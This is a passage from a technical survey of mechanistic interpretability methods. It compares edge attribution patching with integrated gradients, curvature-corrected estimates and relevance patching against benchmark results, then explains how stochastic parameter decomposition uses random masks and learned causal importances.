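With m = 1, the only point is the clean prompt, and the method reduces to edge attribution patching (EAP). Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. The last blend is the clean prompt, so the method needs only one run on the corrupted prompt and five forward-and-backward runs. This takes about 16 units of compute, compared with 4 for attribution patching.

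EAP-IG blends the inputs only at the embeddings, and the network computes all later activations from that blend as usual. These activations don't generally move in straight lines, so completeness fails for their scores. Suppose that blending by a fraction α moves an activation to α², and that the loss is the square of that activation. As α goes from 0 to 1, the loss changes by 1, but EAP-IG multiplies the activation's total change, 1, by the average gradient, ⅔, and gives a score of ⅔. Averaging the gradient over more points on the path doesn't correct this error.

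Marks et al. (2024) proposed interpolating activations instead. Their method keeps the clean prompt and moves the outputs of one sublayer, such as all the heads in a layer, in a straight line from their clean to their corrupted values. It then does the same for the next sublayer. The components within a sublayer share a path, so their scores do sum to the effect of patching the whole sublayer. But GPT-2 small has 24 sublayers of heads and neurons, so using five points per path takes 120 forward-and-backward runs instead of 5.

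A straight path in the weights differs from both because the prompt stays the same while the network changes. The closest of these methods is one that Hanna and colleagues found in the code of Miller and co-workers. It sets every component at once to a blend of its current output and its corrupted one, which is the formula for a mask with a counterfactual baseline. With a baseline of zero, this would be the same as scaling down all the components' output weights together. The effect of scaling down several layers then compounds, as it does on a weight path.

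The choice of path matters most for a component whose output is the same on both prompts. EAP-IG and the method of Marks et al. give its outgoing connections a score of zero, because z′_u − z_u is zero. On a weight path to zero, the same component may have one of the largest scores in the network.

### How well EAP-IG predicts patching

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They judged a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the gap between clean and corrupted performance that remains when every connection outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. EAP-IG circuits were always about as faithful as EAP circuits or more faithful. Their faithfulness was higher by around 0.1 for comparing years and by at least 0.2 for naming a capital's country. On subject–verb agreement, EAP circuits recovered none of the performance gap until they contained 1,000 connections,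 partly because EAP gave too low a score to the connection from the embeddings to the first block of neurons.

EAP-IG's scores themselves were not consistently more accurate than EAP's. Measured against the results of activation patching on each connection, the two methods' average errors differed by much less than the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores had the higher linear correlation with the measured effects, above 0.8 on every task, but EAP ranked the full list of connections more accurately. EAP-IG's ranking was more accurate only among the top 50 or so connections.

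EAP-IG can find better circuits without estimating single effects better, and one reason is that testing a circuit means ablating many connections together. A score that includes interactions may predict the result of that test better than a score that excludes them. The experiments don't prove this, since raising the scores of a few essential connections that EAP misses where the gradient is flat would also help. EAP-IG also doesn't have an advantage on every task. On the task of choosing the right name, circuits built from measured single effects quickly exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 when both used the difference between the two names' scores as the loss.

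Three points gave results as good as fifty on the three tasks that Hanna and colleagues checked, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 for images. The two prompts are much closer together than a photograph and a black image. Hanna and colleagues also suggest that finding a good circuit doesn't require an accurate integral.

Results from an even simpler method support that suggestion. It averages the gradients at just the clean and corrupted prompts, which takes only 6 units of compute, and EAP-IG beat it on one of the six tasks. The averaging would be less reliable for a full ablation. In the redundant pair, the two end gradients give each component a score of 1, twice the correct share.

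Marks and co-workers' layer-by-layer method found circuits about as faithful as EAP-IG's but used more compute. EAP-IG beat the all-at-once method on every task except choosing the right name. This is the closest available evidence on shared mask paths, and it isn't encouraging, although it comes from one small model and one kind of baseline.

Checking that a circuit contains the expected components is a poor substitute for testing the circuit as a whole. The smallest EAP circuit that contained 90% of the components in the name-choosing circuit researchers had found by hand had a faithfulness of 0%.

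### How the variants rank on the benchmark

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares the methods on more models. It builds circuits of ten sizes, containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. From the faithfulness f(k) of a circuit with a fraction k of the connections, it computes two scores, the first of which is the one used earlier to compare baselines:

- circuit–model distance, CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk, for which 0 is best
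- circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk, for which higher is better

CMD penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, while CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well and can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75, the value that results if a circuit recovers none of the full model's behaviour with half the connections and all of it with every connection.

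Both scores depend mainly on large circuits. If a method's circuits failed completely at every size up to 2% of the connections and were perfect from 5% upwards, its CMD would be only about 0.03. But Hanna and colleagues were aiming for circuits with 1% to 2% of the connections.

The table gives the CMD for seven of the eleven combinations of model and task. The last column is for connections ranked by their exactly measured individual effects. Measuring these took too much compute for the larger models.

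| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Layer by layer | Exact single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, choosing the right name | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, choosing the right name | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2 2B, choosing the right name | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | |
| Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | |
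| Llama-3.1 8B, easy science questions | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | |
| Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG performs best on average by both scores, but its lead by CMD is small. Over all eleven combinations, CMD averages 0.068 for EAP-IG, 0.075 for EAP and 0.095 for the layer-by-layer method. The lead over EAP depends on a single result, the name task in Qwen. Without that result, EAP leads, with an average of 0.068 against 0.073 for EAP-IG.

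In the small model with a known circuit, the layer-by-layer method did best. It ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it with probability 0.81, compared with 0.73 for EAP, 0.71 for EAP-IG and 0.44 for random scores.

Measuring the effect of each ablation exactly worked surprisingly badly, with a CMD of 0.49 on one Qwen task and a probability of only 0.28 in the model with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer examples for this method because it runs slowly, and the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of many together. A small sample should pull the probability towards one half, so it doesn't easily explain a result well below that. If interactions between ablations are responsible, even perfectly accurate estimates of each ablation's separate effect would be the wrong input for choosing a circuit.

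### Correcting the gradient with curvature

By contrast, Zhang and Wang try to estimate each individual effect more accurately. Correcting a neuron's estimate by the curvature of its own activation function gave errors above 750%, so they compute the curvature of the whole network's response instead.

The Hessian H of a large activation vector is too big to store, but the correction uses only its product with the shift δ. One backward pass computes the gradient g and keeps a record of that computation. A second backward pass differentiates the number g·δ, which gives Hδ. The corrected estimate is then g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ. In the example with the loss (4m − 3)², the correction changes the first-order estimate from −8 to −8 + 16 = 8, which is the true effect.

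The second-order term also gives the reliability score described earlier. Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the components with high scores and report that this gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the compute. But computing the score already requires the second-order term, and adding that term to the estimate takes no extra compute. Correcting only the flagged components therefore saves compute only if the correction requires more computation than the score, as a multi-step correction does.

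The multi-step correction divides the shift into K equal parts. It starts at the original activation, estimates the effect of moving by δ/K from the gradient and curvature there, moves on, and repeats the calculation at each new point. The error bound for one part is L₃‖δ/K‖³/6, and K such parts give

|error| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ / (6K²).

Doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. The midpoint rule for integrated gradients achieves the same rate. Under the same assumption, its error with N midpoints is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(24N²), a quarter of the bound for N curvature steps, and each point needs one backward pass instead of two. When both masks of the redundant pair fall together, five curvature steps estimate the joint effect of 1 as 0.96, the same value that five midpoints gave.

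### What the error table shows

The table adds the five-step correction and integrated gradients to the earlier comparison with activation patching, and it uses the same measure of error, in per cent. Integrated gradients here use a separate path for each head.

| Model and task | First-order | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
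| GPT-2, comparing numbers | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Pythia-410M, comparing numbers | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing the right name | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, recalling facts | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
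| Gemma-2-2B, choosing the right name | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing numbers | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | |

On the name task, the multi-step correction removes more than 80% of the first-order error in GPT-2 and Llama, and in Pythia it removes the error that a single step adds.

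The remaining errors are harder to explain. Multi-step correction and integrated gradients should both approach the true effect as the number of points grows. On factual recall they agree to within half a percentage point, yet both are off by 32% to 64%. Two methods with different numerical errors would be unlikely to agree so closely if the cause were too few points. Using more points also didn't help on the name task in Pythia, where the error of integrated gradients was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. The gradients and the direct measurements may therefore measure the effects of slightly different interventions, for example at different positions in the text. Whatever the cause, the large first-order errors on factual recall are poor evidence against Taylor expansion, because most of the error remains after these two methods correct for the expansion.

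Zhang and Wang emphasise a comparison from the same Pythia task. They measure compute in backward passes per head, and five curvature steps take 10 while integrated gradients with 35 points takes 35. The curvature method had the lower error, 18.03% against 18.47% (p = 0.022), with 3.5 times less compute. But integrated gradients with 10 points, which takes the same compute as the curvature method, had an error of 17.26%, which is no worse (p = 0.62 for the difference). At 10 backward passes per head, the two methods were statistically tied in seven of the nine combinations that include both, and the curvature method had the lower error in the other two, by 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points.

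They also report a win "at matched cost ~40", with 17.57% against 18.77%. The lower figure is the median of three runs with 5, 10 and 20 steps, which by their own measure of cost come to 10, 20 and 40, or 70 in total.

### Why integrated gradients seemed to need 25 GPU-days

Zhang and Wang estimated that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model, and left the method out of the comparison at that scale. Their estimate assumes a separate path for each head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points on each path requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt.

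Patching each head directly would take about a thirtieth of that compute, or 20 GPU-hours. Zhang and Wang needed those measurements anyway to calculate the errors in the table.

They report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for their own one-step correction, and explain that two backward passes are enough for all the heads at once. That shortcut appears to change what the method estimates. If δ contains the shifts of all the heads, one head's part of Hδ combines that head's own curvature with its interactions with every other head. The correction then adds half of those interactions to the head's score. For a quadratic loss, the result is exactly the shared-path score rather than the effect of ablating that head alone. Isolating each head's effect requires a separate curvature calculation per head.

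The error table includes no shared-path method, but Zhang and Wang timed one, EAP-IG, on GPT-2. It scored all 32,491 connections in 4.9 seconds, compared with 1.6 for EAP and 4.5 for the five-step correction. Separate paths are therefore the obstacle at 8 billion parameters, and integrated gradients remain practical without them.

They also compared circuits on six combinations from the benchmark, using the five-step correction. For this test they computed each connection's correction in isolation, which must take far longer than 4.5 seconds.

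| Model and task | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: five steps | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG | CMD: five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, right name | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, right name | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2 2B, right name | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
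| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

The corrected scores beat EAP-IG by both measures in five of the six cases. This weakens the explanation that shared paths find better circuits because they include interactions, since an accurate estimate of isolated effects did even better. It is also hard to reconcile with the benchmark, where exact single effects, which the five-step correction is supposed to approximate, gave poor results. How much interactions matter for choosing circuits will remain unclear until someone reruns the exact measurements on the same examples.

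EAP-IG consistently beats EAP on CPR, but its results on CMD are mixed. Its lead in the benchmark came from the name task in Qwen, where EAP's CMD was 0.15, but here that figure is 0.04. The benefit of following a path is therefore clearer for finding components that help the model than for reproducing its behaviour.

### Which components benefit from the correction

How much it helps to include curvature depends strongly on where the network is patched. In Pythia-410M, one curvature step cut the median error from 4.1% to 1.1% for attention heads, and from 35.2% to 11.7% for neurons patched before their activation function. For neurons patched after it, the error fell only from 4.3% to 4.0%. Deleting a neuron's outgoing weights changes the network after the activation function, so first-order estimates may already be accurate enough for that kind of ablation.

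Zhang and Wang also tested replacing activations with zeros instead of values from another prompt. For GPT-2 on the name task, the median first-order error was 13.2% with zeros and 4.9% with values from other prompts, which is consistent with the larger shift that zeroing usually causes. A curvature step reduced these errors to 2.2% and 0.9%. In Pythia-410M, the error was lower with zeros (9.4%) than with values from other prompts (13.3%), so the effect of zeroing is not always harder to estimate.

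In a smaller comparison on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, they tested their own implementation of the repairs by Kramár and colleagues. The repairs lowered the median error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the curvature correction lowered it to 1.0%. However, they describe the attention repair as linearising the softmax, whereas Kramár and colleagues recompute it exactly, so the original repair may reduce the error more than this test suggests.

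### Curved paths, relevance patching and consistency

Other methods still multiply by the change in activation but replace the average gradient. EAP-GP (2025) follows a curved path between the two prompts, choosing each step from the difference between the gradients on the clean and corrupted inputs to avoid regions where the loss is flat. A curved path can pass through points with useful gradients that a straight one misses, but changing the path also changes each component's share of the total, and the intermediate points no longer correspond to equal amounts of ablation.

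Relevance patching (RelP) uses only one backward pass and no path. It replaces the gradient with a signal that passes backwards through the network under rules designed to keep the total attribution constant from layer to layer. Zhang and Wang cite both methods as producing more faithful circuits, but they left RelP out of their comparison because it scores different units.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it took the top 10% of attention heads and blocks of neurons as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. Both methods were consistent across examples for these components, with the task's circuit covering a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. For single neurons, the medians were only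 3.9% and 4.5%.

The two methods nevertheless found quite different circuits. Their scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Changing the scoring method also changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of 0.23, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

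This suggests that much of EAP-IG's consistency comes from ranking the same components highly on every task. In the two Gemma-2 models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in its circuits were blocks of neurons. Whole blocks probably shift more between prompts than single heads do, and EAP-IG multiplies by that shift when it computes a score. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, compared with 5.4 points for RelP. So a ranking can be consistent across examples and still contain little information about the task.

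Scores also vary with the pair of prompts. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 analysis by Méloux and co-workers that found EAP-IG unstable when the prompts or settings changed. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores components without corrupted prompts. The method averages the gradients of the weights over paraphrases of the same prompt, finds the directions that account for 95% of the variation within each layer, and scores each component by its share of those directions. The paper reports results comparable to or better than EAP and its variants on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. But the method takes all its gradients from the intact network and doesn't multiply them by the change that an ablation would make, so its scores can rank components but don't estimate the effect of an ablation. In the redundant pair, both gradients would be zero.

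## Random masks in stochastic parameter decomposition

Every method described so far scores components that someone chose in advance, such as attention heads, neurons or the connections between them. Parameter decomposition looks for the components as well as scoring them. It splits a network's weight matrices into parts that add up to the original weights, and searches for a split in which the network needs only a few parts on any one input. Goodfire, the company where the method's main developers now work, compares the result to a very fine-grained mixture of experts, a type of network that sends each input through only a few of its blocks.

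Training such a split requires working out which parts each input needs, and doing so again whenever the parts change. One of the small experiments described below did this for 164 million inputs. Ablating every part separately each time would take far too long, so the earliest method used gradients instead.

### Keeping the top k parts by gradient

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January of that year. Each of its components is a full set of weights, as large as the network itself. For each batch of data, APD works as follows:

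1. Estimate how much each component matters on each input, using the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights.
2. Add together the components with the highest scores, k per input on average, and run the network with only their sum as its weights.
3. Adjust these active components so that the run reproduces the original network's output.

The training loss has two further terms. One pushes the components to sum to the original weights, and the other penalises active components for spanning more ranks or layers than necessary.

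The score in step 1 is a first-order estimate, with the usual weaknesses. In the redundant pair, both components score 0 and rank below any component with a nonzero gradient. If neither makes the top k, the network runs without both of them and the loss is 1. Training then adjusts the active components until they supply the missing output. Bushnaq and colleagues make the general objection that systematic errors in the scores train the wrong components to perform the computation.

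APD's results were also very sensitive to k, and nobody knows in advance how many components a realistic network needs per input. Components outside the top k receive no gradient from step 3, so if a component is wrongly left out, step 3 cannot correct the mistake.

APD also needs a lot of memory and compute. Storing 10,000 components takes 10,000 times as much memory as storing the network. Step 1 needs one backward pass for each output number, or about 50,000 per batch for a language model with that many possible next tokens. Braun and colleagues suggest that using random combinations of outputs might reduce this to one.

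### From APD to learned importances

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), published in June 2025, replaces the full-size components with rank-one pieces and the gradient scores with a learned function. It splits each weight matrix W into C subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

The vector V_c reads from the layer's input and U_c writes to its output. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, a subcomponent needs 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the whole matrix. C can be larger than the rank of the matrix, so SPD can separate more computations than the matrix has dimensions.

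The method then computes a causal importance g for each subcomponent on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues first calculate h_c = V_c·a, which measures how strongly the layer's input activations, a, match the subcomponent. They feed this number to a tiny network with one hidden layer, usually of 16 neurons, whose output, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is g. Each subcomponent has its own tiny network, and all of these networks train together with the vectors U and V.

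The importance sets the range of permitted masks. For each subcomponent and input, SPD draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

m = g + (1 − g)r,

which is uniform between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, SPD may remove it completely, shrink it by any amount or leave it alone. The masked forward pass uses the weights

W′(r) = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ,

with different masks for every input in the batch. The ideal is that the output stays the same for every possible choice of all the r's. No program can check infinitely many masks, so SPD checks random ones.

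### The four losses

Write f(x | W) for the network's output on input x, and D for a measure of the difference between two outputs, such as squared error or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With N weights, M matrices and S mask samples per step, the losses are:

- *Faithfulness*: (1/N) Σ (W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ)², summed over all weights
- *Stochastic reconstruction*: (1/S) Σ_s D(f(x | W′(r⁽ˢ⁾)), f(x | W)), with every matrix masked
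- *Layerwise reconstruction*: the same difference with only one matrix masked and the others intact, averaged over the M matrices and S samples
- *Importance minimality*: Σ |g|ᵖ, summed over all subcomponents, with p > 0

The total is

faithfulness + β₁ · stochastic + β₂ · layerwise + λ · minimality.

The faithfulness loss trains the subcomponents to sum to the network's weights. If every importance were 1, no mask would change anything, and the reconstruction losses could reach zero without a useful decomposition. The minimality loss prevents this by pushing every importance towards 0. A subcomponent should therefore keep a high importance only on inputs where removing some of it would change the output.

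Masking every matrix at once makes the reconstruction loss noisy, so Bushnaq and colleagues added the layerwise version. If the subcomponents sum exactly to the original weights, the layerwise loss only adds emphasis to masks that the first loss already permits, those that leave all but one matrix intact. In a later paper on language models, Bushnaq and colleagues say that the two losses worked better together than either did alone, because the combination covers a more varied set of ablations.

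### Gradients through the masks

Training has to adjust g even though the masks are random. SPD draws r without reference to g and then calculates m from both, so m changes smoothly with g. By the chain rule,

∂D/∂g = (1 − r) · ∂D/∂m.

If each mask were either 0 or 1, with probability g of being 1, a small change in g would usually leave the sampled mask unchanged, so the ordinary gradient could not pass through the mask to g.

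A subcomponent with an importance of 0 is still partly present on almost every draw, with an average mask of ½. Gradients therefore still reach its vectors U and V, whereas APD's top-k step blocks gradients to the components it leaves out. As a result, SPD can correct subcomponents that it has wrongly marked as unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that one mask sample per training step was enough. Each input gets its own draw, so a batch of 4,096 inputs tests 4,096 different sets of masks. In the redundant pair with both importances at 0, the loss has a mean of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.162 across draws. Over a batch of that size, the mean loss has a standard error of 0.0025, and the next step draws new masks.

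### What importances the redundant pair receives

Suppose the subcomponents are fixed and only their importances can change. The loss max(0, 1 − m₁ − m₂)² is zero at the intact network, so it can serve as the difference D.

With g = (0, 0), both masks are uniform between 0 and 1. Their sum s has density s for values below 1, so the expected loss is

∫₀¹ (1 − s)² s ds = 1/12.

Random masks therefore detect that the pair matters, because half of all draws have m₁ + m₂ below 1.

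More generally, as long as g₁ + g₂ is below 1, the expected loss is

(1 − g₁ − g₂)⁴ / [12(1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)].

For the loss to be zero for every permitted mask, it must be zero when both masks are at their lowest values, g₁ and g₂. This requires g₁ + g₂ ≥ 1. Many pairs of importances meet that condition, and the exponent p in the minimality loss decides between them:

| Importances | Penalty, p = 0.5 | Penalty, p = 1 | Penalty, p = 2 |
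|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 |

An exponent below 1 therefore selects one component and marks the other as removable. An exponent above 1 gives both an importance of 0.5, so each may lose half its strength. Both results correctly describe which masks are safe, but a researcher who read them as rankings would draw different conclusions about the same network.

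The importances satisfy g₁ + g₂ ≥ 1 only if the penalty is negligible. Take p = 1, a single reconstruction loss with weight β, and a penalty with weight λ. Starting from g = (0, 0), raising either importance slightly reduces the expected loss at a rate of ¼, which is worth β/4, and adds to the penalty at a rate of λ. Once λ reaches β/4, it no longer pays to raise either of them. For smaller penalties, the total is lowest when both importances are equal, with these values:

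| λ/β | Importance of each | Expected loss | Loss with both masks at their lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.0006 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.007 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.058 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 or more | 0 | 0.083 | 1 |

In the last row, SPD classifies both components as unimportant, although removing both increases the loss by 1. The optimisation has worked correctly, because removing both completely is only one corner of the permitted square, and the average increase over the square is only 1/12.

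### Causal importance is not an effect size

The other methods in this comparison estimate how much the loss changes. A causal importance is a learned estimate of how far a subcomponent may be ablated, given everything else that may be ablated at the same time. Ablating either member of the redundant pair alone has no effect, but an importance of 1 for one of them is still correct because the other may be ablated too.

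The reverse mismatch occurs for components without a backup. Suppose a component's loss is c(1 − m)², so that removing it costs c. With p = 1, the best importance is

g = 1 − 3λ/(2βc),

or 0 if this is negative. For λ = β/100, the results are:

| Cost of removal, c | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0 | 0.85 | 0.985 | 0.9985 |

Removing the last subcomponent does a hundred times as much damage as removing the second, but their importances differ by only 0.15. Importance separates negligible subcomponents from the rest, and above that threshold it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Finding the loss change still requires ablating the subcomponent and measuring the loss.

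Bushnaq and colleagues similarly point out that a network may still compute the right output after losing an important subcomponent, because later parts compensate. The subcomponent can then be important in their sense even though the output does not depend on it.

### What partial ablations cover

The possible masks of two components form a square, with the intact network at (1, 1). A Taylor estimate uses only that corner, and single ablations use the two corners next to it. The shared path follows the diagonal from (1, 1) to (0, 0). Random masks with both importances at 0 can fall anywhere in the square, so they detect changes that don't appear in any derivative at (1, 1).

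Removing both components of the redundant pair is harmful. Bushnaq and colleagues also consider the opposite case, a pair of components that can be removed together but not separately, for instance because their effects on the output cancel. The loss (m₁ − m₂)² is a simple example.

| | Redundant pair | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the intact network | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing one | 0 | 1 |
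| Effect of removing both | 1 | 0 |
| Shared-path score of each | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected loss with both importances at 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Importances needed for zero loss | sum of at least 1 | both 1 |

The shared path gives the cancelling pair a score of 0, because the two effects cancel at every point along the diagonal. Random masks reduce the two components by different amounts, so their effects no longer cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues want both components to count as important here, since the network is using both.

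Random masks also discourage splitting a weight unnecessarily. Suppose the network multiplies every input by a weight of 1. A decomposition could write this weight as 1 + 1 − 1 and use the first piece on inputs of type A, the second on inputs of type B and the third on none. The pieces sum to the original weight, and only one is important on any input. If SPD used the importances themselves as masks, the output on an input of type A would be exactly right. With random masks, the two unimportant pieces are partly present in different amounts, so they don't cancel, and the expected squared error for an input of 1 is 1/6. Keeping the original weight as a single piece gives the same minimality loss and no error.

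COAR, the regression method described earlier, uses random ablations to score existing components, while SPD uses them to adjust the components until most can be ablated without effect.

### Toy models of superposition

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose correct decomposition they knew or could argue for. The simplest squeezes many input features through a few dimensions and then tries to recover them:

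output = ReLU(Wᵀ W x + b).

Each feature is active on 5% of inputs, with a value between 0 and 1. Because features are rarely active together, the network can represent them with overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Column c of W matters only when feature c is active, so the correct decomposition has one subcomponent per column.

One trained network had 5 features in 2 dimensions, and another had 40 features in 10 dimensions. In the smaller one, SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them matched the columns of W, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. In both networks, the average cosine similarity between each column and its best-matching subcomponent was 1.000, so the directions were essentially exact.

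The subcomponents' lengths were also close to correct, unlike APD's. A harder version of the experiment inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the squeeze and the recovery. The network uses that matrix on every input, so splitting it by feature would be wrong. The table gives the average length of the matched subcomponents divided by the length of the true columns.

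| Network | SPD | APD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.993 | about 0.9 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.010 | about 0.9 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | 0.992 | did not find the decomposition |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | 1.031 | did not find the decomposition |

APD's components shrank because its simplicity penalty acts on the strength of their weight matrices. Shrunken components no longer sum to the original weights, so other components have to make up the difference. SPD's simplicity penalty acts only on the subcomponents' importances. If an importance falls from 1 to 0.95, the mask can take any value between 0.95 and 1, but the subcomponent doesn't shrink.

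In the smaller network with an identity matrix, SPD found exactly two subcomponents for that matrix, although more were available. Two is the fewest rank-one matrices that can sum to it.

### Toy models with more functions than neurons

The next network must compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 input features with only 50 neurons, so it has to spread each function over several neurons. SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per feature. It split the matrix applied to the neurons' outputs into 50 subcomponents. These were important together on nearly every input, so Bushnaq and colleagues interpret them as one component of rank 50. APD had divided the second matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per feature.

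They consider SPD's answer more accurate and attribute APD's to a poor choice of k. However, they were unsure beforehand which was right, so this part of the experiment doesn't test SPD against a known answer. The count of 100 for the first matrix is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the run started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix. The match between individual subcomponents and features is better evidence.

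The features are also easy to separate at the input. Their 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space are almost certainly linearly independent, so 100 rank-one pieces can each read one feature without interference from the others. The experiment tests whether SPD can separate functions that share neurons, but not whether it can separate features that overlap too much for linear readouts to distinguish.

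Spreading the neurons over several layers removes one of these doubts. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix and found 100 functions, each using neurons in both layers. With 17 neurons in each of three layers, it started with 500 per matrix and found all 102 of the network's functions. APD worked poorly with more than two layers because it was too sensitive to its settings.

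The results depended on the random starting point in both networks. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions were systematically a little too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why. Because each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, they also had to group subcomponents from different layers into whole mechanisms, which required knowing the correct answer.

### Setting the penalty

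SPD removed the need to guess k, but the penalty weight λ still has to be set correctly. Bushnaq and colleagues varied λ in the one-layer network and recorded the importances while one feature was active. When λ was too small, several subcomponents of the first matrix were important for the same feature. When λ was too large, the importances fell far below 1 and the reconstruction loss rose, as in the calculation for the redundant pair.

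"Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" suggests several checks for a network without a known decomposition. The sum of the unmasked subcomponents should perform as well as the original network, and at least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs. Another check is to insert an identity matrix into the network and see whether SPD recovers it as a single component of the right rank. Without noise or interference, any penalty above zero would be enough, but real networks have both.

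### The error caused by negative masks

In the same sweep, a large penalty also seemed to split the second matrix into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one for each feature, when it should have had 50. This looked like a serious weakness, because a penalty that was slightly too large would make SPD produce structure that the network did not have.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this splitting to the function that limits importances to between 0 and 1. A strict limit is flat outside that range, so a subcomponent pushed below 0 would get no gradient and could never recover. To avoid this, the 2025 version gave the function a slope of 0.01 below 0. If the tiny network's output was −20, the importance used for masking became −0.2, and the mask could fall anywhere between −0.2 and 1.

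A negative mask reverses a subcomponent's contribution instead of just removing it. The original reasoning was that a subcomponent with no influence on the output could also be reversed safely. The minimality loss used a different version of the function that stayed at 0 for all negative outputs, so it did not discourage negative importances.

The corrected version sets the mask's lower limit to exactly 0 in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it still lets through 1% of the gradient whenever that gradient would raise the importance. With this change, the spurious splitting "largely disappears". Bushnaq and colleagues say negative masks made training unstable but do not explain how the instability produced the extra pieces. In a post about the 2026 paper, they call the problem a "math bug" and conclude that negative causal importances are a bad idea.

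The correction removes the evidence that a large penalty splits matrices into extra pieces, but a poor choice of λ can still do harm. In the redundant pair, masks never fall below 0, yet a large penalty drives both importances to 0.

### From toy models to transformers

The next applications were also small. Bushnaq and colleagues report that earlier work used parameter decomposition to identify induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy task, and applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next.

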